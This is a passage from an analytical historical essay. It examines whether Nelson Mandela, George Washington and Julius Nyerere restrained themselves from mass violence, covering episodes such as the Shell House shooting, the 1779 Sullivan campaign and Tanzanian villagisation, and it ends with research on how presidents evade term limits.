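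MK broke its original rules while Mandela was in prison. In 1983, for example, its members set off a car bomb outside the air force headquarters in Pretoria, killing 19 people, including the two bombers.

### Negotiating during the violence

President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC on 2 February 1990 and released Mandela nine days later. That same month Mandela told a huge crowd in Durban to throw their guns, knives and machetes into the sea. ANC supporters in the region had been fighting for years with Inkatha, a mainly Zulu movement led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi. In August the ANC announced in the *Pretoria Minute* (1990), a joint statement with the government, that it was "suspending all armed actions with immediate effect". MK, the ANC's armed wing, did not disband, so the ANC could have resumed the armed struggle if the talks had failed.

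Some of its members disliked the decision. The Aspen Institute's *The End of the Rainbow Nation Myth*, an essay critical of the settlement, reports that Chris Hani, an MK commander, questioned it because he doubted that the men who had run apartheid would simply hand over power.

The next four years were the most violent of the apartheid era. About 16,000 people died in political incidents before the election of April 1994, according to *The Boipatong massacre and South Africa's democratic transition* (Simpson, 2011). Most died in Natal and around Johannesburg, where ANC and Inkatha supporters fought for control of townships and workers' hostels.

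People still disagree about who was responsible for the killing. The police had secretly funded Inkatha's rallies and trade union, and in 1986 the army trained 200 Inkatha members as paramilitaries. A police unit under Eugene de Kock also supplied guns to Inkatha hostels. Many South Africans believed that a "third force" within the security services was organising the killing to weaken the ANC. Some of the scholars Simpson discusses think de Klerk deliberately combined negotiation with covert attacks. The journalist Patti Waldmeir accused him only of "negligent ignorance". Anthea Jeffery blames the ANC, which she believes was waging a "people's war" against the state and Inkatha.

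South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later attributed about 3,800 killings in Natal and KwaZulu between 1982 and 1994 to Inkatha, 1,100 to the ANC and 700 to the police, based on the testimony it collected. Inkatha discouraged its members from testifying, which probably affected the comparison. Even so, ANC supporters clearly killed a great many people, most of them black. The movement's doctrine of including white opponents did not stop its followers from killing black rivals. Those deaths do not count as mass violence, because the killers were not state agents and many acted over local quarrels, but they limit how much credit the doctrine deserves.

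On the night of 17 June 1992, about 200 men from an Inkatha hostel killed about 40 people in Boipatong, a township south of Johannesburg. Residents said the police had helped the attackers, but Simpson considers the evidence inconclusive. Negotiations had already stalled in May over whether an elected assembly would need 70% or 75% of its votes to approve a new constitution. When Mandela visited the area four days after the massacre, people called for guns and complained that the ANC's leaders were behaving like lambs.

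Mandela replied in dehumanising language, saying that he was no longer dealing with human beings "but animals", and he compared the government to the Nazis. He also repeated a damaging and probably false story that police had shot at a crowd in Boipatong the day before while de Klerk was present. A journalist who saw the shooting said it happened after de Klerk had left.

But Mandela did not call for a return to war. The ANC broke off the talks and organised strikes and demonstrations. Mandela took his complaint to the United Nations Security Council, where he accused the government of "state terrorism" (Doyle, *Mandela asks UN to intervene*, 1992). Raymond Suttner, a member of the ANC's executive, said in the Los Angeles Times' *On the Brink* (1992) that breaking off talks was the surest way of returning to them in the long run.

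Other ANC leaders hoped to bring the government down through street protests, as demonstrators in Leipzig had done in 1989. *The SACP since 1990*, Politicsweb's history of the ANC-allied South African Communist Party, names Ronnie Kasrils as one who was willing to take that risk. In September 1992 he led marchers towards Bisho, the capital of the nominally independent black territory of Ciskei, and Ciskei soldiers killed 28 of them. Less than three weeks later Mandela and de Klerk agreed on the *Record of Understanding* (1992), which cleared the way for new negotiations.

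### Hani's murder and the Shell House shooting

On 10 April 1993 Janusz Waluś, a white supremacist, shot Chris Hani dead outside his home. Hani led the Communist Party and was a hero to many young militants. De Klerk was still president, but Mandela went on television to calm the country, on the night of the murder and again three days later.

Mandela began the second broadcast, *Address to the nation following the murder of Chris Hani* (1993), by pointing out that a white man had committed the murder and a white Afrikaner woman had risked her life to help catch him. He asked white South Africans to join the memorial services, asked the police to show restraint, and told Hani's admirers that anyone who broke discipline would be serving the assassins. He also said that the only lasting solution was an elected government, so the speech put pressure on de Klerk as well as calming the crowds.

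Mandela later said, in remarks published by the Nelson Mandela Foundation, that the services let people express anger that might otherwise have led to a "racist war". The appeals did not stop all the violence. After the first one, The Independent reported that police had killed between one and five people in angry crowds near Johannesburg, and that gunmen had shot at white motorists. But there was no race war, and within two months negotiators had set an election date. Nobody can tell how much of this was due to Mandela, since clergy and local ANC organisers also worked to keep people calm.

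Mandela's conduct was less peaceful at Shell House, the ANC's headquarters in Johannesburg. On 28 March 1994, a month before the election, thousands of Inkatha supporters marched through the city, and ANC guards shot eight of them dead outside the building. Others died elsewhere in the city. The ANC said the marchers had been about to attack.

In June 1995, as president, Mandela told the Senate that he had personally ordered the guards to protect the building even if they had to kill people, and that the order had been necessary. Judge Robert Nugent, who held the inquest, found in 1997 that the guards had not been justified in shooting.

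Mandela was committed to including his opponents, but he was still willing to have some of them killed. His order to use lethal force applied only if the building was attacked, and leaders commonly let guards defend buildings this way. But he gave it in a city where armed political groups were already killing one another, and he must have known that frightened guards might shoot too soon. He publicly defended the order more than a year later, when the election was over and he could have expressed regret.

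### The sunset clauses and the unity government

In October 1992 Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party and a former chief of staff of MK, proposed that the ANC share power with its opponents for three to five years after a new constitution. He also wanted to guarantee the jobs and pensions of white officials, including police and army officers, and to accept some form of amnesty. These proposals became known as the sunset clauses. ANC militants called them "monstrous", according to *ANC radical softens his line* (Carlin, 1992), but Mandela broadly accepted them. The ANC's working committee adopted a version in November after what *Winning democracy in South Africa* (Dixon, 1992) called a fierce debate.

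The interim constitution of 1993 turned these ideas into law. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly had a right to cabinet posts, and a party with 80 seats could name a deputy president. The ANC won nearly 63% of the vote in April 1994. De Klerk became one of Mandela's two deputies, and Buthelezi became minister of home affairs. De Klerk's National Party left the government in 1996, but Buthelezi stayed.

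The interim constitution also promised amnesty for political crimes. Parliament set the terms in 1995, when it created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission under Archbishop Desmond Tutu. Perpetrators had to apply individually and disclose fully what they had done, but they did not have to apologise. Anyone who failed to apply, or who lied, could still be prosecuted. About 7,100 people applied, and the commission refused most of them, often because the crime had no political purpose. In 1999 it refused amnesty to Waluś and to Clive Derby-Lewis, who had supplied the gun that killed Hani.

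### Could the ANC have won by force?

The rival explanation is that the ANC compromised because it was too weak to do anything else. Slovo supports that reading. He told Carlin that neither side had won the war, so neither would surrender at the negotiating table. He thought that even with 70% of the vote, the ANC would win office without gaining control of the state, because the same people would be running the army, police, courts and civil service the next day. He wanted to give them a reason not to sabotage the new government. "My motivation is purely selfish," he said, and he denied that he was trying to soothe white fears on moral grounds.

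We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out that the ANC also had no civil service ready to take over. White-owned companies controlled most of the economy and were likely to move capital out of the country if the government frightened them. In early 1990 Mandela was still insisting on nationalising the mines and banks, but he dropped the idea within a few years, partly because foreign investors and business leaders told him it would ruin the economy.

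The ANC's weakness probably explains most of the settlement's details, such as the pensions and the guaranteed cabinet seats. It also explains why the ANC did not try to conquer the country. But it does not explain everything, because a movement that cannot win a war can still kill many civilians. The PAC was much weaker than the ANC and faced the same army, yet in 1992 and 1993 its armed wing attacked white civilians in a golf club, a church and a tavern. The ANC had far more fighters and supporters, and could have done this on a larger scale if its leaders had wanted to. The two movements had split partly over whether white people belonged in South Africa, so the values explanation would predict their different choice of targets.

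The comparison is limited because the PAC had little chance of winning an election, so it had less to lose by wrecking the negotiations. The ANC expected to govern, and it would have lost foreign support, and possibly the election, if it had murdered churchgoers.

Mandela's values also affected which consequences he wanted to avoid, as Gorbachev's had. In 1964 he feared that a civil war would make it impossible for black and white people to live together afterwards. A leader who planned to expel the white population would not have cared about that, and might even have welcomed the bitterness a war would cause.

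### What Mandela could have done as president

If weakness alone had restrained Mandela, he should have become harsher as he grew stronger. He became commander-in-chief in May 1994, and MK's fighters joined the old army to form a new one. Its first chief, Georg Meiring, had served the apartheid government. In 1998 Meiring resigned after passing on a false report of a coup plot, and Mandela replaced him with Siphiwe Nyanda, a former MK commander. By the end of his term Mandela had a loyal general, a large majority in parliament and enormous popularity. A massacre would still have been difficult to organise, but he could have punished his enemies in many lesser ways.

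Mandela could have dismissed white officers and officials in large numbers once he no longer needed them, or harassed the National Party after it left the government, but he did neither. In 1995 the Constitutional Court struck down orders he had made about local government in the Western Cape, a province that the National Party controlled, and he accepted the ruling at once. The next year a court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, of responsibility for a massacre carried out by some of the Inkatha men whom the army had trained. Mandela urged the public to respect the verdict.

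Killings continued in KwaZulu-Natal after the election, which gave Mandela a reason to use force against Inkatha. In 1995 he threatened to cut off the province's funds but did not do so. Buthelezi remained in the cabinet and several times served as acting president while Mandela was abroad. He was acting president in September 1998, when South African troops entered Lesotho to put down a mutiny and dozens of people died. That intervention is part of the record of Mandela's government, though it was far below the threshold for mass violence.

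Mandela stepped down in 1999, although the constitution allowed him a second term. He was 80, had long said he would serve only one, and had already handed the leadership of the ANC to Thabo Mbeki. His age makes the decision less remarkable, but many rulers have stayed in power when they were older and less popular. In his *Closing debate on State of the Nation Address*, in the last session of that parliament, he recalled "the depth of the abyss" from which the country had retreated.

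The main weakness of Mandela's case is that his strongest reasons to use violence came before he controlled the state. Between 1990 and 1994, his supporters were dying and demanding guns. By the time he became president, Inkatha and most of the white right had accepted the election, and he could get much of what he wanted through ordinary laws. He therefore easily passes the tests of sincerity and restraint, but only partly passes those of means and motive.

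After Hani's murder, Mandela had enough influence that a call for revenge might have caused a disaster, even without an army, but he asked for discipline instead. As president, he had personal grounds for revenge and some power to take it, yet he kept to his offer of reconciliation throughout his five years in office. The offer alone would prove little, since Robert Mugabe made a similar one in Zimbabwe in 1980 and later broke it.

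### Victims without justice, and wealth unshared

Critics say that other people bore the consequences of Mandela's generosity. The families of murdered activists, including that of Steve Biko, who died in police custody in 1977, challenged the amnesty law in court because it took away their right to sue or prosecute the killers. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996, reasoning that the old government might not have agreed to the transition without amnesty, and that many of the facts would otherwise have stayed secret. Malan's acquittal gives some support to the second point, since it showed how hard it was to convict senior figures even with a long trial.

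Victims also received little money. The truth commission recommended payments spread over six years, but in 2003 the government gave each recognised victim a single payment of 30,000 rand, then worth about $4,000.

Critics of Mandela's economic record say he secured the Freedom Charter's promise of political equality but gave up its promise to share the wealth. The mines and banks stayed in private hands, and land reform moved very slowly. Leaving former enemies most of their property made it easier to include them, but South Africa still has some of the highest income inequality in the world. Mandela's defenders reply that nationalisation would have driven away investment and hurt the poor, and that his government had inherited heavy debts. They can also point to the more than two million houses that the state had built and given to residents by 2015, which The Conversation's *The legacy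 of South Africa's Freedom Charter 60 years later* calls the Charter's most visible achievement. But fear of capital flight cannot justify every delay, particularly in land reform, where the government missed its own modest targets.

The complaint about justice has grown stronger since Mandela left office. The bargain depended on prosecuting perpetrators who had not received amnesty. The commission passed about 300 cases to the prosecutors, but very few reached a court. In May 2025, after victims' families sued the government, President Cyril Ramaphosa announced an inquiry under the retired judge Sisi Khampepe into whether anyone had blocked the cases. Former presidents Mbeki and Jacob Zuma tried to have her removed, but the Constitutional Court dismissed their application in August 2026 (Thamm, 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*).

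Mbeki has denied interfering and blames the prosecutors. In October 2026 he testified that former generals had approached the ANC in 1996 and said they would not apply for amnesty unless de Klerk and his cabinet did. According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), he said that ANC leaders then applied as a group to "lead by example", and denied making any secret deal. The group application failed because the law required each person to disclose specific acts.

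The inquiry has not reached a conclusion. Ramaphosa extended it for a third time in November 2026 because many witnesses had yet to testify, and it must finish its hearings by 31 March 2027 and report by 31 May, according to SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026). If it finds that politicians stopped the prosecutions, that would mean some killers went free without revealing what they did, which the amnesty law was meant to prevent. Most of the suspected interference dates from after 1999, but the generals made their approach while Mandela was president.

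## Washington and Nyerere, who gave up office

Mandela could have stayed in office for only one more term. George Washington gave up power twice when no law required it, first as commander of the American army after the War of Independence and later as the first president of the United States. Julius Nyerere led Tanzania for almost 25 years and retired while he was still popular. Because so little forced them out, they are probably the best evidence that a ruler's personal character can restrain him. But each also used force on a large scale against people who stood in the way of his plans.

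### The officers at Newburgh

By early 1783 the fighting was almost over, but Congress had not paid its army. Congress could not tax and relied on the states for money, but they often sent nothing. The main force of about 7,000 men was camped near Newburgh, New York. On 10 March Washington learned that his officers had called a meeting for the next day to discuss an anonymous petition. Mount Vernon's *Newburgh Address*, an article from the museum at Washington's home, says the author was probably John Armstrong, an aide to General Horatio Gates. Under the petition's plan, if the war continued, the officers would take the army into unsettled country and leave the public to face the British alone. If peace came, they would march on Congress and demand their pay at gunpoint.

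Washington cancelled the meeting, called another for 15 March and turned up without warning. In his *Address to the Officers of the Army* he called the anonymous summons "unmilitary" and "subversive of all order and discipline", but promised to press Congress for their money. He then tried to read them a letter from a congressman, stumbled over the words and put on spectacles that few of them had seen before. He said he had gone grey in their service and was now going blind. Several officers wept, and after he left they voted to trust Congress. In *An Officer's Account of Washington's Remarks*, published by Teaching American History, one of those present recalled that Washington appeared "not at the head of his troops" but almost as their opponent.

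Historians disagree about how close the army came to a coup. Richards's *Swords in Their Hands* describes a plot by nationalist politicians and some officers to scare the state legislatures into giving Congress the power to tax, by claiming that the army was ready to revolt. If that account is right, the threat was partly a bluff, although the plotters might not have been able to control thousands of angry soldiers. Alexander Hamilton, one of those politicians, wrote to Washington in February suggesting that he quietly guide the army's discontent. Washington answered in April that an army was "a dangerous instrument to play with". In another letter to Hamilton, quoted by the National Constitution Center, he said he had been obliged to rescue the officers from "a gulf of civil horror".

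Washington agreed with much of what the plotters wanted. He thought Congress was too weak and that the officers deserved their pay, so he could have stayed at home and let their threat put pressure on Congress. His refusal is therefore stronger evidence of his character than it would be if he had disliked their cause. But it is weaker evidence of how he would have handled unchecked power, because 7,000 unpaid men could hardly have governed thirteen states with about three million people and their own militias. Washington knew how little he could make those states do, because he had spent eight years begging them for food and boots.

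### Two resignations

On 23 December 1783 Washington returned his commission to Congress, then meeting in Annapolis with only about twenty members present, and went home to his plantation. The painter Benjamin West later said that when King George III heard of the plan, he remarked that it would make Washington the greatest man in the world. The story is second-hand, but it fits the expectation of the time that a victorious general would keep power. Oliver Cromwell, the victorious general of England's revolution, had expelled Parliament in 1653 and ruled until he died.

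Washington returned to public life in 1787 to preside over the convention that wrote the Constitution, and the electors chose him unanimously as president in 1789 and 1792. He had wanted to leave after one term and had asked James Madison to draft a farewell message, but Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson, though rivals, both urged him to stay. In September 1796 he announced in a newspaper that he would not stand again, although no law limited a president's terms and he could probably have won.

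Washington did not object in principle to long tenure. In 1788 he told the Marquis de Lafayette that he saw no sense in barring from office a man whom the public thought best able to serve in an emergency. Later presidents turned his departure after two terms into a rule.

Historians usually explain Washington's resignations partly by the example of Cincinnatus, a Roman who, according to legend, left his farm to become dictator, defeated an invading tribe and went back to farming after sixteen days. Educated Americans knew the story well. Washington's officers named their veterans' society after Cincinnatus in 1783 and made Washington its president. In a 1984 book about Washington and this ideal, Garry Wills argued that Washington gained power by being so ready to give it up. The historian Gordon Wood stresses how much Washington worried about his reputation. When Virginia's legislature gave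 Washington shares in two canal companies in 1785, he wrote anxiously to friends asking how accepting them would look.

Weariness and republican belief must have mattered too. Weariness explains Washington's second departure better than his first. By 1796 he was 64 and newspapers were attacking him over a treaty with Britain, while in 1783 he was 51 and at the height of his fame. Republican belief fits the first departure well, since he had just fought a long war against a king, but many generals have fought for a republic and then taken it over.

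### Whether a desire for honour is a form of humility

A humble person has a modest view of his own importance, or at least does not need other people to confirm it. Washington cared intensely about what people thought of him. If he went home so that people would admire him as a second Cincinnatus, his decision does not seem humble.

A leader who wants honour depends on what his audience admires. Washington wanted the respect of gentlemen who had read Roman history and despised Julius Caesar. Gorbachev wanted the respect of Western leaders who would have been appalled by a massacre. With a different audience, the same desire might encourage conquest. Napoleon also wanted glory, and in the France of his day he could win it on the battlefield. In exile he is said to have complained that people had wanted him to be another Washington.

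But wanting honour need not be shallow. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise from the wish to deserve it, and a man who wants to deserve praise may behave well even when nobody is watching. Washington resigned in front of Congress and the newspapers, so his resignations cannot show which desire moved him. His treatment of people whose opinions did not matter to his admirers is better evidence.

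### The campaign against the Haudenosaunee

The Haudenosaunee, also called the Iroquois or Six Nations, were a confederacy in what is now upstate New York. Most of the Seneca, Cayuga, Onondaga and Mohawk sided with Britain in the war, while most of the Oneida and Tuscarora helped the Americans. In July 1778 British-allied warriors and American loyalists killed about 300 of the men defending the Wyoming Valley in Pennsylvania. American troops burned the town of Onaquaga that October. *Death, economic ruin and depopulation during the Sullivan-Clinton genocide against the Haudenosaunee*, an article in the Haudenosaunee newspaper Two Row Times, says that militiamen there killed children with bayonets. In November a raid on Cherry Valley, New York, killed 16 soldiers and 32 civilians by the usual count, though the article puts the dead at 14.

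Washington responded by sending General John Sullivan to destroy the confederacy's towns. *The 1779 Invasion of Iroquoia* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2025) quotes his order of 31 May 1779. Its immediate goals were "the total destruction and devastation of their settlements" and the capture of prisoners "of every age and sex". Sullivan was to ruin the growing crops and prevent any more planting. Washington also told him to ignore offers of peace until the settlements were in ruins, and wrote that American security would rest partly on the terror this caused.

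About 4,000 soldiers, a large share of the army, burned some 40 towns that summer, along with their orchards and stores of corn. They fought only one major battle. Most of the residents had already fled. *Madam Sacho* (Humanities, 2015), named for a very old woman who stayed behind, describes soldiers walking into empty towns where kettles still stood by the hearth. More than 5,000 refugees reached the British at Fort Niagara, where many starved or froze during the winter.

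Estimates of the deaths differ widely because they count different things. A common figure for Haudenosaunee killed during the campaign is about 200. Two Row Times, drawing on research by Rhiannon Koehler, reports up to 580 deaths in American military records. Over half of these are dated 27 July or 6 October 1779, outside Sullivan's march of 31 July to 3 October, so they may need checking. The newspaper also reports that about 20% of the refugees, roughly 1,000 people, died that winter. Its highest figure, 4,500 deaths in all, comes from the anthropologist Anthony Wallace. This figure may include deaths from other years and causes, since the newspaper says that the Six Nations lost half their population by the end of the war.

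By all of these estimates, soldiers directly killed fewer than 1,000 people, so Washington stays below the threshold for mass violence if only direct killings count. But Benjamin Valentino, whose work the threshold is based on, treats deaths from hunger and exposure as intentional when an army deliberately destroys what people need to live, as Washington ordered his army to do. If the winter deaths count, Washington may have crossed the threshold, and it is not safe to say that he refrained from mass violence.

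Koehler's *Hostile Nations* (2018) calls Washington's campaign against the Haudenosaunee the first genocidal campaign in the history of the United States. Other scholars reject the term, pointing to the earlier raids and to the military aim of ending them. Bowman and Zembo's *Clearing Iroquoia* (2025) calls the campaign a land grab by New York, designed to break the confederacy and clear its people away. The history magazine *American Heritage* objects that Washington seems never to have written down such a purpose. He speculated in western land all his life, so the lack of a document does not settle the matter, but the order he did write is severe whether or not he had a hidden motive. The Haudenosaunee name for him, "Town Destroyer", is weaker evidence than people often suppose, because Oristian's *Battle of Newtown* traces it to an expedition more than two decades earlier.

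Washington also held people in slavery all his adult life. When he died in 1799, 317 enslaved people lived at Mount Vernon, and he owned 123 of them. Most of the rest belonged to the estate of his wife's first husband, and he could not legally free them. As president in Philadelphia, he periodically sent enslaved servants out of Pennsylvania because state law let them claim freedom after six months' residence. One of them, Ona Judge, escaped in May 1796, four months before he announced his retirement, and he was still trying to get her back in the last year of his life. In his will he freed the people he owned, effective after his wife's death. Few other slaveholding founders did as much, but he put off freeing them until he had nothing to lose by it.

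Washington was scrupulous about power over people he counted as fellow citizens but ruthless towards others. White Americans mostly approved of the 1779 campaign, and his circle accepted slavery, so neither threatened his reputation. This fits the view that he resigned in large part for the sake of honour, though a sincerely modest man could also have shared the prejudices of his time.

### Nyerere's salary and his exit

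Nyerere, a former teacher, led Tanganyika to independence from Britain in 1961. In 1964 it united with the islands of Zanzibar to form Tanzania. He wanted a socialism based on *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood", in which people would own land in common, work together and share the results. His party committed itself to this programme in the Arusha Declaration of 1967, and the government nationalised the banks and large companies.

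Nyerere applied the doctrine to himself and his colleagues. He cut his salary to £3,000 a year, then the lowest of any national leader, according to *Only In It for Power and Wealth?* (Thorsen, 2020), a dissertation on the motives of dictators. His Leadership Code banned officials from drawing more than one salary, which angered many ministers.

Thorsen tests Nyerere for five kinds of behaviour that would make little sense for a selfish ruler, and finds four. He built his support among poor, scattered farmers instead of the urban elite, pushed through policies that his supporters disliked, lived on modest pay and left office voluntarily. The fifth, which she does not find, is favouring groups he did not depend on, such as business owners. She concludes that he was sincere but that his policies wrecked the economy.

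Nyerere stepped down as president in 1985, aged 63, after admitting that his policies had failed. The Tanzania specialists Thorsen interviewed thought he could have stayed in office for many more years. He backed Ali Hassan Mwinyi, a Zanzibari known to support economic reform, as his successor, although a more loyal socialist would have protected his legacy better.

Circumstances contributed to Nyerere's decision to leave office. Foreign donors, who had paid for much of his programme, were losing patience by the early 1980s, and the International Monetary Fund wanted reforms he had resisted for years. Leaving allowed someone else to accept them. He also remained chairman of the only legal party until 1990, so he did not give up all his influence at once. But economic failure does not usually make a ruler resign. Mobutu Sese Seko ruined Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), a country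 with far more natural wealth, and stayed until rebels drove him out in 1997.

### Detention, Zanzibar and the planned villages

In 1962 Nyerere's government gave itself the power to detain people without trial. He defended the law by pointing to the weakness of the police and army, but admitted that it "could be a convenient tool in the hands of an unscrupulous government". From 1965 Tanzania was legally a one-party state.

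In January 1964 soldiers mutinied over pay and the continued presence of British officers, and Nyerere hid for two days before asking Britain for help. Afterwards his government detained about 550 people but soon released most of them. Courts sentenced the ringleaders to between five and fifteen years in prison. Many countries have executed soldiers after failed mutinies, so this response is some of the better evidence for his restraint.

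His record in Zanzibar is harder to defend. A revolution there in the same month killed many Arabs and South Asians, and estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to 20,000. Nyerere had no part in it, but three months later he united his country with Zanzibar and left the new regime's leader, Abeid Karume, in charge of the islands. In 1969 mainland officials helped arrest 14 men accused of plotting against Karume, who had four of them secretly executed against Nyerere's wishes. Nyerere continued to tolerate Karume to preserve the union.

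By far the largest use of force under Nyerere was villagisation, which moved rural people from scattered homesteads into planned villages. It was voluntary at first. Wanga (2025), in *Rereading Ujamaa, rethinking freedom*, argues that Nyerere took inspiration from villages that ordinary Tanzanians had set up in the 1960s and tried to spread their practices. In 1968 Nyerere wrote that nobody could be forced into an ujamaa village. But the following year his party dissolved the Ruvuma Development Association, the best-known group of self-governing villages, because it had become more independent than the party wanted.

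Few people volunteered. In 1970, 531,000 people, less than 5% of the mainland population, lived in such villages. According to African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020), the party introduced compulsory moves in 1972 and aimed to have the whole rural population in villages by the end of 1976. In November 1973 Nyerere announced that living in a village was now an order. Mapolu's *Tanzania*, a Marxist critique of the policy, puts the villages' population at about 2 million in 1974, 9 million after the first full year of compulsion and more than 13 million, or about 90% of rural people, in 1977.

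Not all of them had moved, since officials sometimes registered an existing settlement as a village. Mapolu says up to nine million people were moved between 1973 and 1975. The political scientist James C. Scott, whom African Arguments cites, put the number relocated by force at five million or more. He said the resettlement was, by most accounts, the largest such scheme in independent Africa up to that time.

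Officials burned houses to stop people from returning, and often moved them to sites with poor soil or too little water. The Conversation's *The legacy of autocratic rule in Tanzania* calls the resettlement often brutal and says the south suffered most. Some people died, but nobody seems to have produced a reliable count, and the main studies describe no campaign of killing. Harvests fell, and Tanzania began importing about half a million tons of grain a year. The government blamed drought, but Mapolu cites the economist Andrew Coulson, who found that the rainfall records did not support this.

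### Why villagisation did not become mass killing

Forced changes to farming killed millions of people in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and in China around 1960. Nyerere moved a larger share of Tanzania's rural population than either government moved of its own, so the low death toll there needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is what Nyerere wanted from the peasants. Stalin took grain from Soviet peasants to feed cities and pay for industry, and kept taking it while they starved. Nyerere's stated aim was to bring people close enough together to give them schools, clinics and clean water. After 1973, as Mapolu describes, his government cared less about communal farming than about where people lived. Most families could keep growing their own food, although often on worse land or further from home.

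Nyerere's doctrine also named no group of peasants as enemies, whereas Stalin set out to eliminate the kulaks, supposedly rich peasants, as a class. Nyerere denounced exploiters, but Thorsen classes his ideology as largely inclusive, and it was meant to benefit farmers. On Christmas Day 1971, a farmer in the Iringa region shot and killed the regional commissioner, who had been pressing for collective farming. The state tried and hanged the farmer but did not take revenge on others.

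In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott gave more weight to the state's limited capacity. He argued that the Tanzanian government was too weak, as well as unwilling, to use Stalin's methods, and that peasants blunted the policy by running away, smuggling and working slowly. They had room to run away because there were almost 17 hectares of land per rural household on average. Nyerere never faced organised armed resistance, so he did not have to decide whether to crush it. Foreign aid helped pay for the imported grain that prevented a famine. The aid did not restrain the coercion, since according to Thorsen donors, particularly Scandinavian ones, kept supporting Nyerere until the early 1980s.

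A similar programme in Ethiopia was far deadlier. In 1984–86 the military government of Mengistu Haile Mariam moved about 600,000 people, far fewer than Nyerere had, and by common estimates at least 50,000 of them died. Mengistu also called himself a socialist and received foreign aid, but he was fighting rebels, and he sent people weakened by famine hundreds of miles to unfamiliar, malarial lowlands. The war and the famine make it impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the two leaders. Nyerere probably deserves some credit for Tanzania's lower death toll, as do the peasants and the donors, but the absence of a civil war also helped. He also took a serious risk with other people's lives, since a bad harvest without foreign grain could have killed a great many of them.

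### Recognising humility before the outcome

People call Washington and Nyerere humble largely because they gave up office. If that is the evidence for their humility, it is circular to say they gave up office because they were humble. A useful account of character has to rest on something observers could have seen before they left.

Later verdicts on a ruler are a poor guide to his motives. *Deconstructing Ujamaa* (Ibhawoh and Dibua, 2003) opens with press reactions to Nyerere's death in 1999. *Forbes* called him a "longtime dictator" and said praise for him was misplaced, while *Newsweek* asked how a man could wreck an economy and die a national hero. Thorsen treats experts' opinions of a ruler's motives as secondary evidence because the results of his policies are likely to influence them. She trusts an opinion more when it goes against the speaker's feelings. For instance, all the Ugandans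 she interviewed about Idi Amin disliked him intensely but thought he was sincerely patriotic.

Some of the evidence for Nyerere's sincerity does not depend on his leaving office, so it is not circular. Without his departure, he still shows three of the four remaining signs in Thorsen's test, and the pay cut and the Leadership Code came nearly two decades before he retired. An observer in 1967 could have seen that he was not in politics for money. But Robespierre lived in rented rooms and was known as "the Incorruptible", and Thorsen also counts Pol Pot, whose rule killed well over a million Cambodians, as ideologically motivated. Indifference to wealth helps identify a sincere ruler, but it does not show whether he will refrain from mass violence.

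A leader can be modest about money without being modest about his own judgement. Nyerere lived simply, but he decided that he knew better than millions of farmers where they should live. He had doubts about force in 1968 and overrode them in 1973, when persuasion was not working. His admission of failure in 1985 showed a humility that mattered more than his modesty about money, but by then the villages had existed for a decade.

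Washington gave clearer signals in advance that he would give up power. In December 1776, with the war going badly, Congress granted him sweeping powers for six months. He replied that the sword should be the first thing laid aside once the country's liberties were secure, and he used the powers sparingly. Such a promise proves little by itself, since Cromwell refused the crown in 1657 but kept the power that went with it. Handing power back is better evidence. The electors of 1789 trusted Washington as president partly because he had given up command of the army, and he gave up the presidency eight years later.

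Even resigning is not always a sign that a leader does not care for office. Nyerere resigned as prime minister in January 1962, six weeks after independence, to rebuild his party in the countryside, but he returned as president that December and stayed for 23 years. Nor could a Seneca or Tanzanian family have predicted from even a long record of giving up power whether soldiers or officials would burn down their house.

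## Term limits, and subordinates who can refuse

Washington and Nyerere left office although nothing forced them to. A sceptic can answer that such men are too rare to rely on, and that most rulers behave only as well as other people make them. On this view, the important safeguards are a fixed date when the president has to leave and officers who might refuse to shoot. A country with both could survive a bad ruler instead of having to hope for a good one.

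### Why a date helps

A term limit helps a president's opponents act together. Each takes a risk by resisting alone, and without a rule they may never agree on when he has gone too far. A limit of two five-year terms settles that in advance. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, point out that anyone can tell by counting when a president has reached the limit. Violations of free speech are easier to deny. China's government routinely ignores the free-speech clause in its constitution without amending it, but in 2018 the legislature formally removed the limit on Xi Jinping's tenure, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour.

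A fixed departure date also gives ambitious politicians less reason to plot a coup, because they can wait for the vacancy, and a president who doesn't fear a coup has less reason to purge them. Mexico's ruling party governed for about seventy years, but its presidents left on schedule after one term each. A term limit does not, however, restrict what a president can order while in office. In October 1968, Mexican soldiers and police shot student demonstrators in the capital, killing dozens and perhaps hundreds.

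### How presidents stay anyway

Versteeg and colleagues surveyed almost every country that had a presidential term limit after 2000. Up to August 2018, they counted 234 expiring terms in 106 countries and 60 attempts to evade the limit. They report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. (Sixty is only 26% of 234, so that third presumably excludes presidents who lost office early.) About a third of the attempts failed.

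None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it, and about 60% of them succeeded. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9% of voters approved an amendment that allows him to stay until 2034. Five presidents brought in a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, and all of them succeeded. Six relied on judges to interpret the limit away, and five succeeded. Three delayed elections, all successfully. The least reliable method was to install a successor they expected to obey them, which failed in four of six cases because successors often stop obeying. It worked for Vladimir Putin in Russia, where Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency from 2008 to 2012 and then returned the office to him.

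Courts rarely helped enforce term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, but Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that had halted an attempt, and courts assisted in 30% of the successful attempts. Popular resistance was much more effective. Amendments failed in Burkina Faso and Paraguay after protesters set fire to the parliament buildings. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba abandoned his amendment the day before it was due in parliament, when he realised he might lose.

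Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, recommend a milder rule that makes presidents leave office but lets them return later. They argue that a would-be authoritarian is more likely to accept a temporary exit than a permanent one, and that his rivals can grow stronger while he is away. Russia had such a rule in 2008. Putin obeyed it, but he kept control as prime minister and his rivals did not grow stronger.

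### Departures and evasions since 2018

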